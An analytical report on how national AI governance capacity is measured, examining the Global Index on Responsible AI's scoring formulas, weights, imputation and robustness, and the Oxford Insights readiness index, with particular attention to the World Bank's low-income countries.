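# Measuring how well countries can govern AI, from national indices to safety institutes, with a focus on low-income states

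## What is being measured, and in which countries

AI governance capacity is a state's ability to make, apply and enforce rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past decade, consultancies, universities and international organisations have started to score countries on it, or on something close to it. According to *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of seven such rankings, governments and development institutions increasingly rely on the scores when they set budgets and write strategies. But a government can publish a national AI strategy without employing any official who could examine an AI system before a ministry buys it.

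Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists Ethiopia among the countries that have recently put a national AI strategy in place. The list draws on data about published strategies collected by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The report advises readers to treat the count as a sign of intent, since it leaves out whether anyone has carried the strategies through. Ethiopia therefore gets the same mark on the report's map whether it has a capable team behind its strategy or nobody.

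A state's formal capacity is the laws, strategies and bodies it has on paper, while its working capacity is what those laws and bodies demonstrably do. A ministry can have no working capacity even when a strategy promises it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists what working capacity requires: staff who can procure and test a system before use, people who monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it, reliable data, funding that continues after the strategy's launch, and a way for regulators with overlapping mandates to coordinate.

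A few governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies with technical staff who evaluate advanced AI systems or develop ways to evaluate them, whatever their official names. The American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Prabhakar and colleagues cite it among the sources that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026. Reaching a finding like that requires people who can run the models, because reading policy documents isn't enough.

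### Four abilities in one score

Most published scores are composite indices, which rescale and weight many indicators and combine them into a single number. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country has an AI law. The combined number tends to mix a country's separate abilities to build AI, use it in public services, adapt to its effects, and govern it.

Building AI takes researchers, companies and computing power. Stanford HAI measures part of this by counting large AI supercomputers with state backing. Between 2018 and 2025, the count rose from 3 to 44 in Europe and Central Asia, while South Asia had reached 2 by 2025. The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, also mostly measures the capacity to build AI, since it ranks countries on implementation, innovation and investment. Using AI in public services depends on more ordinary things, such as procurement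 offices that can handle an AI contract and civil servants who understand roughly what they have bought. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index covers this capacity. Adapting to AI means coping with its effects on the economy, for example by retraining displaced workers and supporting them in the meantime.

Regulators are concerned with a country's ability to govern AI rather than to build it. A country that imports nearly all its AI may still have a lot to govern, because a foreign-made system that screens loan applicants or allocates public benefits can discriminate wherever it is used.

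Much of the confusion comes from the words "readiness" and "preparedness". "Readiness" usually means how far a country meets an index's criteria for adopting or governing AI. "Preparedness", as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses it, means how well a country could adapt to AI's effects. Levy Yeyati distinguishes the two as capacity to adopt and capacity to adapt. For institutions, he puts the existence of a strategy and a data law under readiness, and agility, regulation and enforcement under preparedness. His distinction therefore partly repeats the one between formal and working capacity.

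In practice, measures of preparedness and resilience overlap. Levy Yeyati treats the IMF's AI Preparedness Index as a measure of resilience, concerned with social protection, flexible labour markets and adaptable regulation. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the same index as a measure of preparedness for AI adoption. Both readings are defensible, because digital infrastructure and skilled people help a country both adopt AI and cope with the results. But a minister can't tell from the score which of the two to work on.

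The Global Index on Responsible AI, run by Adeleke and colleagues, comes closest to measuring governance itself among the instruments that cover many countries. It scores countries from a human rights standpoint. However, 15 of its 38 indicators describe general conditions in a country, including the affordability of devices, the share of low-carbon energy and a measure of peace. Adeleke and colleagues reasonably include these because such conditions can support or constrain responsible governance, but a country could raise its score on one of them by building a hydroelectric dam without getting better at regulating AI. Prabhakar and colleagues instead describe each jurisdiction's computing power, economy and workforce as background and exclude them from the policy score.

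The choice of what to measure can greatly change a country's rank. According to Levy Yeyati, Estonia ranks 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise's. The gap arises because the two indices measure different abilities.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Indicators also differ in whether they measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are resources, chiefly staff and money. Outputs are what a government's institutions produce, such as laws and reports. Outcomes are the harms prevented or remedied. For example, a data protection authority might hire five engineers (an input), who audit a system that decides welfare claims and publish a report (an output). If people whom the system wrongly refused then receive their benefits, that is an outcome.

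Outputs are the easiest to count from a distance, because governments publish them. The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI draws on 376 policy frameworks, 828 government-led initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives across 135 countries, all documented from public sources. That is an average of fewer than three frameworks per country. The first edition mainly recorded whether a framework existed and how enforceable its type was. Researchers now also check whether each framework provides for an implementing body, an implementation plan, a budget estimate and arrangements for monitoring. These checks come closer to measuring working capacity, but a budget estimate shows only planned funding, and someone would have to look at the accounts to learn whether the money arrived.

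Prabhakar and colleagues state the same limit more bluntly. They score what a country's policies provide on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results.

Outcomes are harder to measure. The nearest thing to an outcome measure in the Global Index is a penalty for governments that deploy AI in ways the project judges unacceptable, such as social scoring or discriminatory public service systems. Adeleke and colleagues concede that this evidence depends on publicly documented cases or credible reports, which may be scarce where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted. A clean record can therefore mean that a government is restrained or that nobody was able to document its abuses. Staff counts and statutes are less affected by this problem, which is one good reason index builders keep using them.

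### Which countries are low-income

"Low-income" is one of four groups into which the World Bank sorts economies on 1 July each year. The sorting is based on gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous calendar year, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. The Bank converts the figures to dollars with the Atlas method, which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds for inflation. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the current edition covers 218 economies and holds until the end of June 2027. The groups help determine which countries can get concessional loans and development assistance.

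Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds now in force, all in GNI per person for 2025:

| Group | GNI per person, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High income | more than $14,375 |

*World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a medical society's copy of the July 2026 list, places 25 economies in the lowest income group. Twenty-one are in sub-Saharan Africa: Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique, Niger, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Uganda. The other four are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen.

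Countries can enter or leave the low-income group for reasons unrelated to their institutions. Togo left this July. Its economy did grow, but the World Bank says the deciding factor was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised estimated income per person. Ethiopia had no classification on 2024 data and is now back in the group. Anyone who compares the average score of low-income countries across two years should first check that the average covers the same countries.

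Other labels cover quite different groups of countries. "Global South" has no agreed membership list. "Developing" commonly means everything below high income, currently 131 economies, so fewer than one in five developing countries are low-income. The World Bank's lending categories do not match its income groups either. In its lists for the previous fiscal year, Guyana is both a high-income economy and a client of the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for concessional lending, while North Korea is low-income but has no lending category.

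Terms such as "lower-income" and "Global South" can include countries that are not low-income, so findings about these groups may not apply to low-income states. Stanford HAI reports particular momentum in national AI strategies among "lower-income economies", and names seven countries with new ones: Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Only Ethiopia is low-income. Ghana, Nigeria and Nepal are lower-middle-income, Sri Lanka moved up to upper-middle this July, Jamaica is upper-middle-income and Costa Rica is high-income. Levy Yeyati objects that indices judge rich countries and the Global South by the same standard, but he draws his cases from Latin America, which has no low-income countries, and two of his three main examples, Chile and Uruguay, are high-income. His argument may well apply to Malawi or Chad, but showing that would require evidence from those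 countries.

### The instruments, from 2017 to 2026

Oxford Insights published its first readiness index in 2017, and Tortoise Media followed with its Global AI Index in 2019. Both began as ways to compare how well placed countries were to benefit from AI. Instruments that focus on governance came later. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI and the IMF's index both appeared in 2024. The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE) grew from 39 indicators in its first edition to 43 in 2025. By late 2025 there were enough rankings for Levy Yeyati to compare them with one another. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out this year, as did the policy framework of Prabhakar and colleagues and an index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that monitors how far countries have implemented the OECD's recommendation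 on AI.

The table lists the main instruments in order of coverage. The country counts in rows one, two, four, five and six come from Levy Yeyati, and the questions are paraphrased. Where no single indicator count applies, the fourth column lists the main areas.

| Instrument and publisher | Latest edition | Countries covered | Indicators or main areas | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, Oxford Insights | 2025 | 183 in the edition Levy Yeyati compared, at least 12 of them low-income | Data governance, procurement, public workforce | Could the government put AI to use in public services? |
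| AI Preparedness Index, IMF | 2024 | 174, at least 12 of them low-income | Digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, regulation | Could the country adopt AI and absorb its effects? |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues | 2026 | 135 | 38 indicators | Does the country govern AI in line with human rights? |
| Global AI Index, Tortoise Media | 2024 | 83 | Implementation, innovation, investment | How strong is the country's AI sector? |
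| AGILE | 2025 | up to 40 | 43 indicators | How developed is the country's AI governance? |
| AI vibrancy tool, Stanford HAI | Edition current in 2025 | 36 | Research output, notable models, responsible AI research | How active is the country in AI research and development? |
| Evaluation framework, Prabhakar and colleagues | 2026 | 7 countries and the European Union, none low-income | Criteria scored against policy texts | What do the country's AI policies provide on paper? |

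Measures that ask more specific questions cover fewer countries. The most detailed comparison of policy covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The poorest of these, India, is a lower-middle-income country. Prabhakar and colleagues chose these jurisdictions for their contrasts and say the set cannot represent governments in general. A sample of 36 or 40 countries covers less than a fifth of the economies the World Bank classifies, and there is little reason for rankings of research and investment to start with the poorest.

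Wide coverage is less useful than the country totals suggest. Levy Yeyati averaged the three broadest indices (Oxford Insights, the IMF and the first edition of the Global Index), and the result included 13 low-income countries. Togo has since left the low-income group, so the average covers 12 of today's 25 low-income countries. It omits Afghanistan, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Yemen.

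How countries were selected for the Global Index helps explain such gaps. Adeleke and colleagues chose countries based on whether they could find suitable researchers and whether partner institutions already supported the work there; governments had no say. Using local researchers is a strength, since they know the country's law and can read its documents in the original language. But relying on them makes the index most likely to miss states at war or closed to outsiders, where researchers are hardest to recruit and outside readers have the fewest other ways to learn what the government does with AI.

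## How evidence becomes a country score in the Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 17 of today's 25 low-income countries. Its makers publish their formulas, scoring script and collected evidence, so anyone can recalculate a country's score by hand. The process starts with a researcher in each country and ends with a ranking of 135 countries.

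### Collecting and checking the evidence

The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African organisation that publishes the index, recruited more than 150 people through what it calls an "open and competitive process". *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 135 country researchers answered a survey of up to 382 questions, many of which appear only after a particular answer to an earlier one. The questions cover four main topics: national laws and policies on AI ("frameworks"), government programmes, projects and institutions ("initiatives"), the work of civil society organisations, and harmful uses of AI by the state.

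Each answer needs a public source, such as a law or a ministry's report, and the team archives a copy. The questionnaires, guidance and reviewers' comments are in English, even when the sources are in other languages. The current edition covers evidence up to 30 September 2025, so a law passed after that date will count only in the next edition.

Adeleke and colleagues describe three rounds of checks. A country coordinator or regional supervisor first checks the submission for omissions. A global reviewer then checks the coding decisions against the evidence and can return the questionnaire several times. Finally, a central team compares countries to catch cases where researchers coded similar evidence differently.

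These checks should catch most mistakes in what a researcher submits, but they are less likely to catch what the researcher missed. If a ministry has a capable inspection team but publishes nothing about it, a reviewer abroad is unlikely to know. Adeleke and colleagues accept that differences in how much governments publish may affect the results. They do not report how often two researchers working separately on the same country would agree. With roughly one researcher per country, that figure would help readers judge whether a gap of a few points between countries is meaningful.

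### What a law is worth in points

The AI Policy part of the index has 17 indicators, including safety and security, labour protections and public procurement. For each one, a country can earn up to 16 points for frameworks and up to 6 for initiatives. The framework points have five components:

| Component | Points | How a country earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 0 to 12 | Binding law 12; non-binding policy, strategy or white paper 10 or 11; guideline 7; draft 1 |
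| Scope | 0 or 1 | The framework applies across sectors |
| Consultation | 0 or 1 | The government consulted stakeholders |
| Operationalisation | 0 to 1 | Average of four yes-or-no items: implementing body, plan, budget, monitoring |
| Thematic coverage | 0 to 1 | Share of the indicator's listed topics that the framework covers |

For laws, researchers record only the implementing body and monitoring, so each is worth half a point. For guidelines and drafts, they don't record consultation or operationalisation, so a guideline can score at most 9 points and a draft at most 3.

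Initiatives are simpler. Each one that a researcher records earns 2 points, up to a maximum of three. The indicator score is then:

AI Policy indicator = (framework points + initiative points) ÷ 22 × 100

This last step is a form of normalisation, which means putting measures with different units on one scale.

Norami, an invented low-income country, illustrates how the indicator on access to redress and remedy is scored. Its parliament is debating a data protection bill that would let people contest automated decisions, much as Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law does. The bill applies to every sector, binds both public bodies and companies, and covers two of the indicator's four topics. The table shows Norami's score as the bill becomes law and the government starts to act on it.

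| Stage | Framework points | Initiative points | Total out of 22 | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill before parliament | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| Law in force after a public consultation | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 65.9 |
| Law also provides for an implementing body and monitoring | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 | 70.5 |
| Ministry runs three workshops on the law | 15.5 | 6 | 21.5 | 97.7 |

Norami reaches 97.7 out of 100 before anyone has obtained redress. Most of the gain comes from passing the law. Providing for a body to implement it and for monitoring adds 1 of the 22 points. Making those provisions on all 17 indicators would add about 2.7 points to the country's final score, since 1 point out of 22 is 4.5 out of 100 and AI Policy makes up 60% of the total. Three recorded initiatives on every indicator would add about 16.4 points.

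A regulator that is operating can also count as an initiative, which would add 2 points and bring its total to 3 of the 22. Two workshops would still earn more, with 4 points, because the formula counts initiatives regardless of their size, cost or permanence.

Low-cost initiatives are more common than costlier ones. Adams and colleagues looked at how governments had acted on their frameworks and found training courses and workshops in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in 28, standards or certification mechanisms in 23, and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22. The second edition of the index does record more of what governments do than the first, which allowed only one government action for each theme.

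The rules for combining frameworks also have some odd effects. When researchers record two frameworks for an indicator, the score is the average of the two, on the assumption that they complement each other. If Norami adds a guideline worth 8 points to its law worth 15.5, its framework score falls to 11.75, although it has more rules than before. If the law bound only public bodies, it would receive half as many points on its own, or 7.75, and adding the same guideline would raise the score to 11.75, because the halving applies only when there is a single framework. An exemption for defence and security removes 10% of a framework's points. For Norami's law that is 1.55 points, more than the implementing body and the monitoring are worth together.

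### From 38 indicators to one number

The 17 AI Policy indicators form one of three groups, which the makers call pillars. Civil society engagement has 5 indicators, and enabling conditions, meaning the general state of the country, have 15. The remaining indicator is a penalty for harmful government use of AI. The indicators also fall into five dimensions. One covers the government's own use of AI in public services, and the other four are trust and safety, labour and skills, ethics and sustainability, and inclusion and diversity. For each dimension, Adeleke and colleagues average the indicators in each pillar and then combine the pillars:

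Dimension score = 0.6 × AI Policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Final score = average of the five dimension scores × penalty multiplier

Norway, for example, ranks first with a final score of 75.3. Its pillar scores of 71.2, 42.9 and 94.1 are weighted 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and it has no penalty.

The weights are based on judgement. For the first edition, members of the core team each divided 100 points among the pillars according to how relevant each pillar was to responsible AI and how reliable its data were. Government frameworks and actions received 80% of the weight and non-state actors 20%. The present weights still treat governments as most important but also include enabling conditions. Adeleke and colleagues say civil society has a low weight partly because it influences policy indirectly and partly because the data are patchy, and they hope to raise it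 once the data improve.

The data are patchy partly because the civil society score depends on counting projects by civil society organisations. Each project's score is the share of the dimension's topics it addresses, so a project that addresses three of four topics scores 0.75. If it is the only project found in that dimension, a reduction for small numbers cuts the 0.75 to 0.19. A country whose organisations are active but publish little will therefore score close to zero.

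The structure also produces weights that nobody chose directly, because each dimension counts for a fifth of the total however many indicators it contains. An AI Policy indicator makes up 4% of the final score in a dimension with three such indicators and 3% in a dimension with four. The ethics and sustainability dimension has only two enabling conditions, rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, so each makes up 3%. Trust and safety has five, including cybersecurity and data protection, so each makes up 1.2%. A country's electricity mix therefore counts as much as its rules on AI safety and security, and two and a half times as much as its cybersecurity.

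This strongly affects low-income countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, scores 17.1 on ethics and sustainability, its best dimension. Researchers recorded no points for it in AI Policy. Chad, which generates most of its power from oil, scores 3.6 on ethics and sustainability.

### Older indices inside the new one

The indicators for the 15 enabling conditions all come from other organisations. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores political systems, supplies those on egalitarian democracy and on civil society's ability to hold governments to account. The World Bank supplies the rule of law indicator from its Worldwide Governance Indicators and the public service delivery indicator from GovTech, its dataset on digital government. Others come from the World Justice Project, the International Telecommunication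 Union, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Global Peace Index. Several of these sources are composite indices, so their authors' weights and judgements carry over into the final score.

Adeleke and colleagues put these indicators on the 0 to 100 scale by a different method, called min-max normalisation. The weakest country in the sample gets 0, the strongest gets 100, and the rest fall in between:

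Score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

Suppose the values on an external index run from 0.1 to 0.9, and a country with a value of 0.3 scores 25. If the weakest country drops out of the next edition and the lowest value becomes 0.2, the same country scores 14, even though its own value is still 0.3. A low-income country's score for enabling conditions therefore depends partly on whether researchers managed to cover the countries in worse condition. AI Policy scores don't have this problem because their maximum is fixed at 22 points.

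### Filling the gaps with neighbours

External sources also have gaps. The World Justice Project, for example, has data for only 116 of the 135 countries. Where a value is missing, Adeleke and colleagues first look for one from an earlier year in the same source. If they find none, they estimate it (imputation), by default using the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. If no such group exists, they widen the region but keep the income group.

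The Central African Republic lacks three of the 15 values. Under the default rule, its estimates would come from the other low-income countries in Middle Africa that the index covers, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo. If those two scored 15 and 25 on labour rights, the Central African Republic would receive 20, whether it had unusually good labour inspectors or none at all. This method is based on the assumption that a poor country governs as well as other poor countries nearby, so a country's poverty helps determine its score. Any correlation between income and index scores would therefore be partly a result of the imputation rule.

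Imputation has little effect on the index as a whole. Across the 15 indicators, the sources cover 96.4% of countries on average, and the makers' robustness checks found that imputation changed most ranks little. The main exceptions were Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine, which each moved by ten places or more when the auditors replaced the estimates with zeros. Leaving the gaps empty would be no more neutral because, as Adeleke and colleagues point out, averaging only the available indicators in a group is equivalent to filling each gap with their average. Basing estimates on similar countries is reasonable, but it makes it harder for a low-income country with unusually good institutions to stand out, and this mostly affects the countries outsiders already know least about.

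### The cut for harmful government use

The last step is a penalty for unacceptable government uses of AI. Researchers look for cases in seven categories, including biometric surveillance and AI-driven cyberattacks, and record at most one case in each. The score is multiplied by 0.96 for one case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more. Researchers found cases in 35 countries, and more than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

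The cut is a percentage of a country's score, so high scorers lose the most points. The Netherlands' pillar scores alone would give it 77.2 points and first place, ahead of Norway. The full 10% cut lowers it to 69.5 points and fifth place. Myanmar, with one recorded case, loses half a point.

The Netherlands also keeps a public register of government algorithms and has a binding law on access to government information. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that countries which disclose more may suffer from detection bias, because their failures are easier to find, and that a government engaged in serious violations can still score fairly well. Uganda is the only low-income country with a recorded case, and it loses 0.7 points.

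### How firm the ranks are

Adeleke and colleagues report a statistical pre-audit that tested how far the ranking depends on choices like these. They call it independent but don't name the auditor. Daniela Benavente, one of the paper's seven authors, also co-wrote the guide to the auditing tool, and Adams and colleagues thank her for the index's statistical review. The audit may therefore be less independent than they describe, although its tests are detailed and several of the findings are unflattering.

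The tool recalculated the ranking with 47 alternative models. Forty-two of them combine seven ways of normalising the data, three sets of weights (the official weights, equal weights and random weights within a set range) and two ways of averaging the pillars. The other five use only the order of the countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

Countries in the middle of the ranking moved a lot, while those at the top and bottom hardly moved. Across only the linear models, which keep the gaps between countries in proportion, 65.2% of countries shifted by ten places or fewer. The published ranges are narrower than these shifts might suggest because they come from 15 linear models that use ordinary averaging, after the auditors removed each country's best and worst result.

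Kenya ranks 50th, and the retained models place it between 50th and 59th. Uganda ranks 107th, with a range of 106 to 122, so its official rank is close to its best. South Africa ranks 77th, with a range of 48 to 79. It scores high on civil society (43.7) and enabling conditions (62.7) but only 10.8 on AI Policy. With the official weights, it trails Kenya by almost ten points. If the three pillars counted equally, South Africa would score 39.1 and Kenya 36.6, after Kenya's deduction for one harmful use. Whether Kenya or South Africa governs AI better therefore depends on how much importance one gives to published policy.

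Geometric averaging changes the ranks most. In an ordinary average, a high score in one pillar can fully make up for a low score in another. A geometric average multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, so a weak pillar lowers the total more, and a zero in any pillar would make the total zero. Zeros are common in this index because many countries have no recorded activity on many indicators. To reduce this effect, the auditors add 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtract 50 at the end.

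Even with that adjustment, the averaging method determines whether Liberia or Somalia scores higher. Liberia scores zero on AI Policy and civil society and 43.4 on enabling conditions. Somalia scores 9.6 on AI Policy, zero on civil society and 21.0 on enabling conditions. Liberia leads by 13.0 to 12.1 with ordinary averaging, but Somalia leads by 11.7 to 10.3 with geometric averaging and the same weights.

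The argument for ordinary averaging is that AI governance is new, so a method that penalizes zeros would mostly penalize countries for starting late. A zero can also mean that a researcher found no document. But ordinary averaging also lets general conditions make up for having no recorded AI policy at all, as in Liberia's score. Adeleke and colleagues keep ordinary averaging and leave the geometric models out of their published ranges. That choice is defensible, but it means the ranges understate how much the ranking depends on method.

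One strength of the index is that no single indicator determines its results. When the auditors removed indicators one at a time, removing low-carbon electricity had the largest effect, and it moved countries by only 34 places in total. The choices that matter are therefore the pillars and their weights.

### The 2026 results for low-income countries

The average score across all 135 countries is about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues report regional averages ranging from 54.2 in Europe to 21.8 in Africa, and averages of 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South. They define North and South using the United Nations' lists of developed and developing economies. They show each country's income group only by colour in their table of scores and give no averages by income group.

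The 17 low-income countries have an average score of 15.0. The other 81 countries in the Global South average about 30, so the overall Global South figure does not represent the poorest states well. The table shows all 17, with the range of ranks from the retained models in brackets. The last column gives the share of each country's pre-penalty score that comes from enabling conditions.

| Country | Rank (range) | Final score | AI Policy | Enabling conditions | Share from enabling conditions |
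|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 66 (65 to 77) | 33.6 | 28.5 | 52.9 | 47% |
| Ethiopia | 73 (69 to 91) | 31.3 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 35% |
| Gambia | 80 (80 to 95) | 28.2 | 27.4 | 37.8 | 40% |
| Malawi | 100 (99 to 104) | 19.7 | 9.4 | 45.5 | 69% |
| Uganda | 107 (106 to 122) | 17.0 | 5.6 | 46.4 | 79% |
| Sierra Leone | 114 (106 to 114) | 14.9 | 1.2 | 43.9 | 88% |
| Mozambique | 120 (118 to 121) | 13.5 | 3.2 | 37.5 | 83% |
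| Burkina Faso | 121 (113 to 121) | 13.1 | 2.9 | 32.6 | 75% |
| Liberia | 122 (120 to 123) | 13.0 | 0 | 43.4 | 100% |
| Somalia | 124 (122 to 131) | 12.1 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 52% |
| Niger | 125 (123 to 126) | 12.0 | 3.7 | 31.7 | 79% |
| DR Congo | 128 (125 to 128) | 11.2 | 0 | 36.8 | 98% |
| Central African Republic | 129 (127 to 129) | 9.4 | 0.6 | 27.5 | 87% |
| Burundi | 132 (130 to 132) | 8.7 | 0 | 27.6 | 95% |
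| Chad | 133 (133 to 134) | 6.5 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 94% |
| Afghanistan | 134 (133 to 134) | 6.0 | 0 | 20.1 | 100% |
| South Sudan | 135 (135 to 135) | 4.0 | 0 | 12.8 | 95% |

About two thirds of the average low-income score comes from enabling conditions, and the share rises to more than four fifths without the top three countries. For most of these countries, the index largely repeats what V-Dem, the World Bank and others had already published about democracy, courts and public services. A donor who funded an AI regulator in Chad and used this score to track progress would mostly be measuring conditions other than AI regulation.

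Rwanda, Ethiopia and the Gambia have substantial AI Policy scores despite their low incomes, and all three rank above Kuwait, a high-income country. The Gambia's policy on protecting children and vulnerable groups online, for example, gives duties to internet providers and the police and puts a national directorate in charge of oversight. The other 14 low-income countries average 2.6 on AI Policy, so the index has very little recorded AI governance by which to distinguish them.

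### Rules without enforcement

Of the 135 governments, 128 show some form of commitment to responsible AI. Where a framework covers an indicator, researchers found at least one government initiative to carry it out in 55% of cases (66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South). The gap between rules and enforcement is probably wider than these figures suggest, because a single workshop counts as an initiative. But poor documentation could also make the gap look wider than it is, because some governments may be doing work that nobody published.

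Binding rules are even rarer. When a framework covers an indicator in the Global South, it is non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the Global North. Part of the difference arises because the index credits EU members with binding frameworks on ten indicators through EU-wide laws. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition. Regional documents count for a country only if they are binding there, so a voluntary regional strategy adds nothing to a low-income state's score.

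Low-income governments buy AI more often than they make it, so they most need capacity in areas such as procurement and disclosure, where the gaps are large. Only 10% of the 39 African countries have a framework on public procurement of AI, and researchers found no procurement initiative in any of them. None has a framework requiring the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

People involved in the project disagree about what the gap means. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, warns against reading low implementation scores as a lack of ambition and points to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff. In another, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that countries in the Global South keep their rules non-binding because they lack bargaining power over the foreign companies whose technology they depend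 on. Opp's explanation would favour funding for staff and equipment, while Dhar's would favour joint negotiation by several countries. The index doesn't measure regulators' staff, budgets or dealings with suppliers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The index also does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims or how AI systems affect people's rights, according to Adeleke and colleagues. In their main report, Adams and colleagues rely more on counts of countries than on scores, partly because turning evidence into scores involves choices that readers may not see. The counts are also more useful to an official in a low-income country. She can look for examples among the 28 countries that have an independent oversight body for AI, but a rank of 107th doesn't help her decide what to build.

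## How other national indices define and score readiness

The Global Index on Responsible AI leaves out eight of today's 25 low-income countries. The Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights includes all of them, because its latest edition scores 195 governments. But rules for AI make up only a modest part of its score.

### What Oxford Insights now measures

Until 2024, Oxford Insights scored how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced this with a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They reasoned that people also benefit from AI outside government offices, for example in schools and clinics, and that governments have to limit AI's harms as well as use it. They also wanted the index to match how governments use it, as a source of advice on their whole response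 to AI.

The new edition has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, grouped into six pillars. For each pillar, the table shows what it covers, Egypt's score, and the average for the 25 low-income countries.

| Pillar | Share of total score | What it covers | Egypt | Low-income average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | National vision for AI, resources, international cooperation | 100 | 12.5 |
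| Governance | 15% | Principles for AI, the state's own practices, conditions for compliance | 67.5 | 28.1 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, networks, data | 47.7 | 25.8 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Testing and use of AI in government, online services | 60.1 | 21.2 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | AI companies, skills, use of AI across the economy | 47.7 | 16.4 |
| Resilience | 10% | Handling of social, economic, environmental and security risks | 61.1 | 26.1 |

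The report describes the pillars but doesn't list the 69 indicators or give the weights, so the shares in the table are calculated from the scores. They reproduce the published totals of 14 countries, from the United States to Fiji, to within a hundredth of a point. The printed totals for Australia and New Zealand are 2.6 and 1.5 points lower than the shares give, but both countries' ranks fit the recalculated totals, so the printed ones are probably left over from an earlier version of the report.

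Under these weights, infrastructure and the AI economy make up half of a country's score, and Policy Capacity and Governance together make up a quarter.

### Policy Capacity and Governance, item by item

The Policy Capacity pillar covers whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, commits resources to it, and cooperates with other countries. Published strategies are the obvious evidence of a vision. Iida and colleagues count 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy in place or under development, while Afghanistan has none and scores zero on the pillar. On resources, they report that Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for AI, but that many countries still lack dedicated funding. Their examples of cooperation are regional strategies and agreements between governments, such as Brazil's with Ecuador on AI skills.

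Researchers appear to award fixed amounts for a few documented items. Morocco, Panama, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, all score exactly 23, although their governments have little in common. Scores on the infrastructure pillar rarely coincide like this.

The name "Policy Capacity" is therefore a little misleading. Switzerland scores 39 on this pillar, below Tajikistan (54) and Rwanda (73), but it is hard to argue that Swiss ministries are worse at making policy. Türkiye scores 77, yet Iida and colleagues note that it has not fulfilled commitments in its national strategy from several years ago. A high score mostly shows that a government has a plan backed by documented commitments, which is a form of formal capacity.

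The Governance pillar also has three parts. The government should have clear principles for developing and using AI while protecting people's rights, apply them in its own departments, and give companies a regulatory environment that can adapt as AI changes. One way to provide that environment is a regulatory sandbox, where firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. Brazil now has one for AI. Iida and colleagues also describe the pillar as covering how a country manages and monitors data.

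General data rules may explain some surprising Governance scores, since a low-income country with a data protection law and no AI rules can apparently do quite well. El Salvador has an AI law and scores 49.8. Chad scores 48.7, despite scoring zero on Policy Capacity and 0.6 on AI Policy in the Global Index. Namibia is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with published guidelines on AI ethics, according to Iida and colleagues, but its 52.9 is far below Rwanda's 78.8.

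Iida and colleagues deliberately avoid favouring one type of regulation. Some governments pass laws, while others pursue the same goals through voluntary programmes, and the index is meant to accommodate both. This is fair to countries with good reasons not to legislate. But the pillar score then doesn't show whether a company would face any penalty for ignoring the rules, which someone harmed by an AI system would want to know.

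### What Egypt's full mark means

Egypt, Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom are the only countries that score 100 on Policy Capacity. The United States scores 92.5. Egypt published the second edition of its national AI strategy in early 2025. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* lists the strategy's six themes as governance, applications, data, infrastructure, the wider AI sector and skills.

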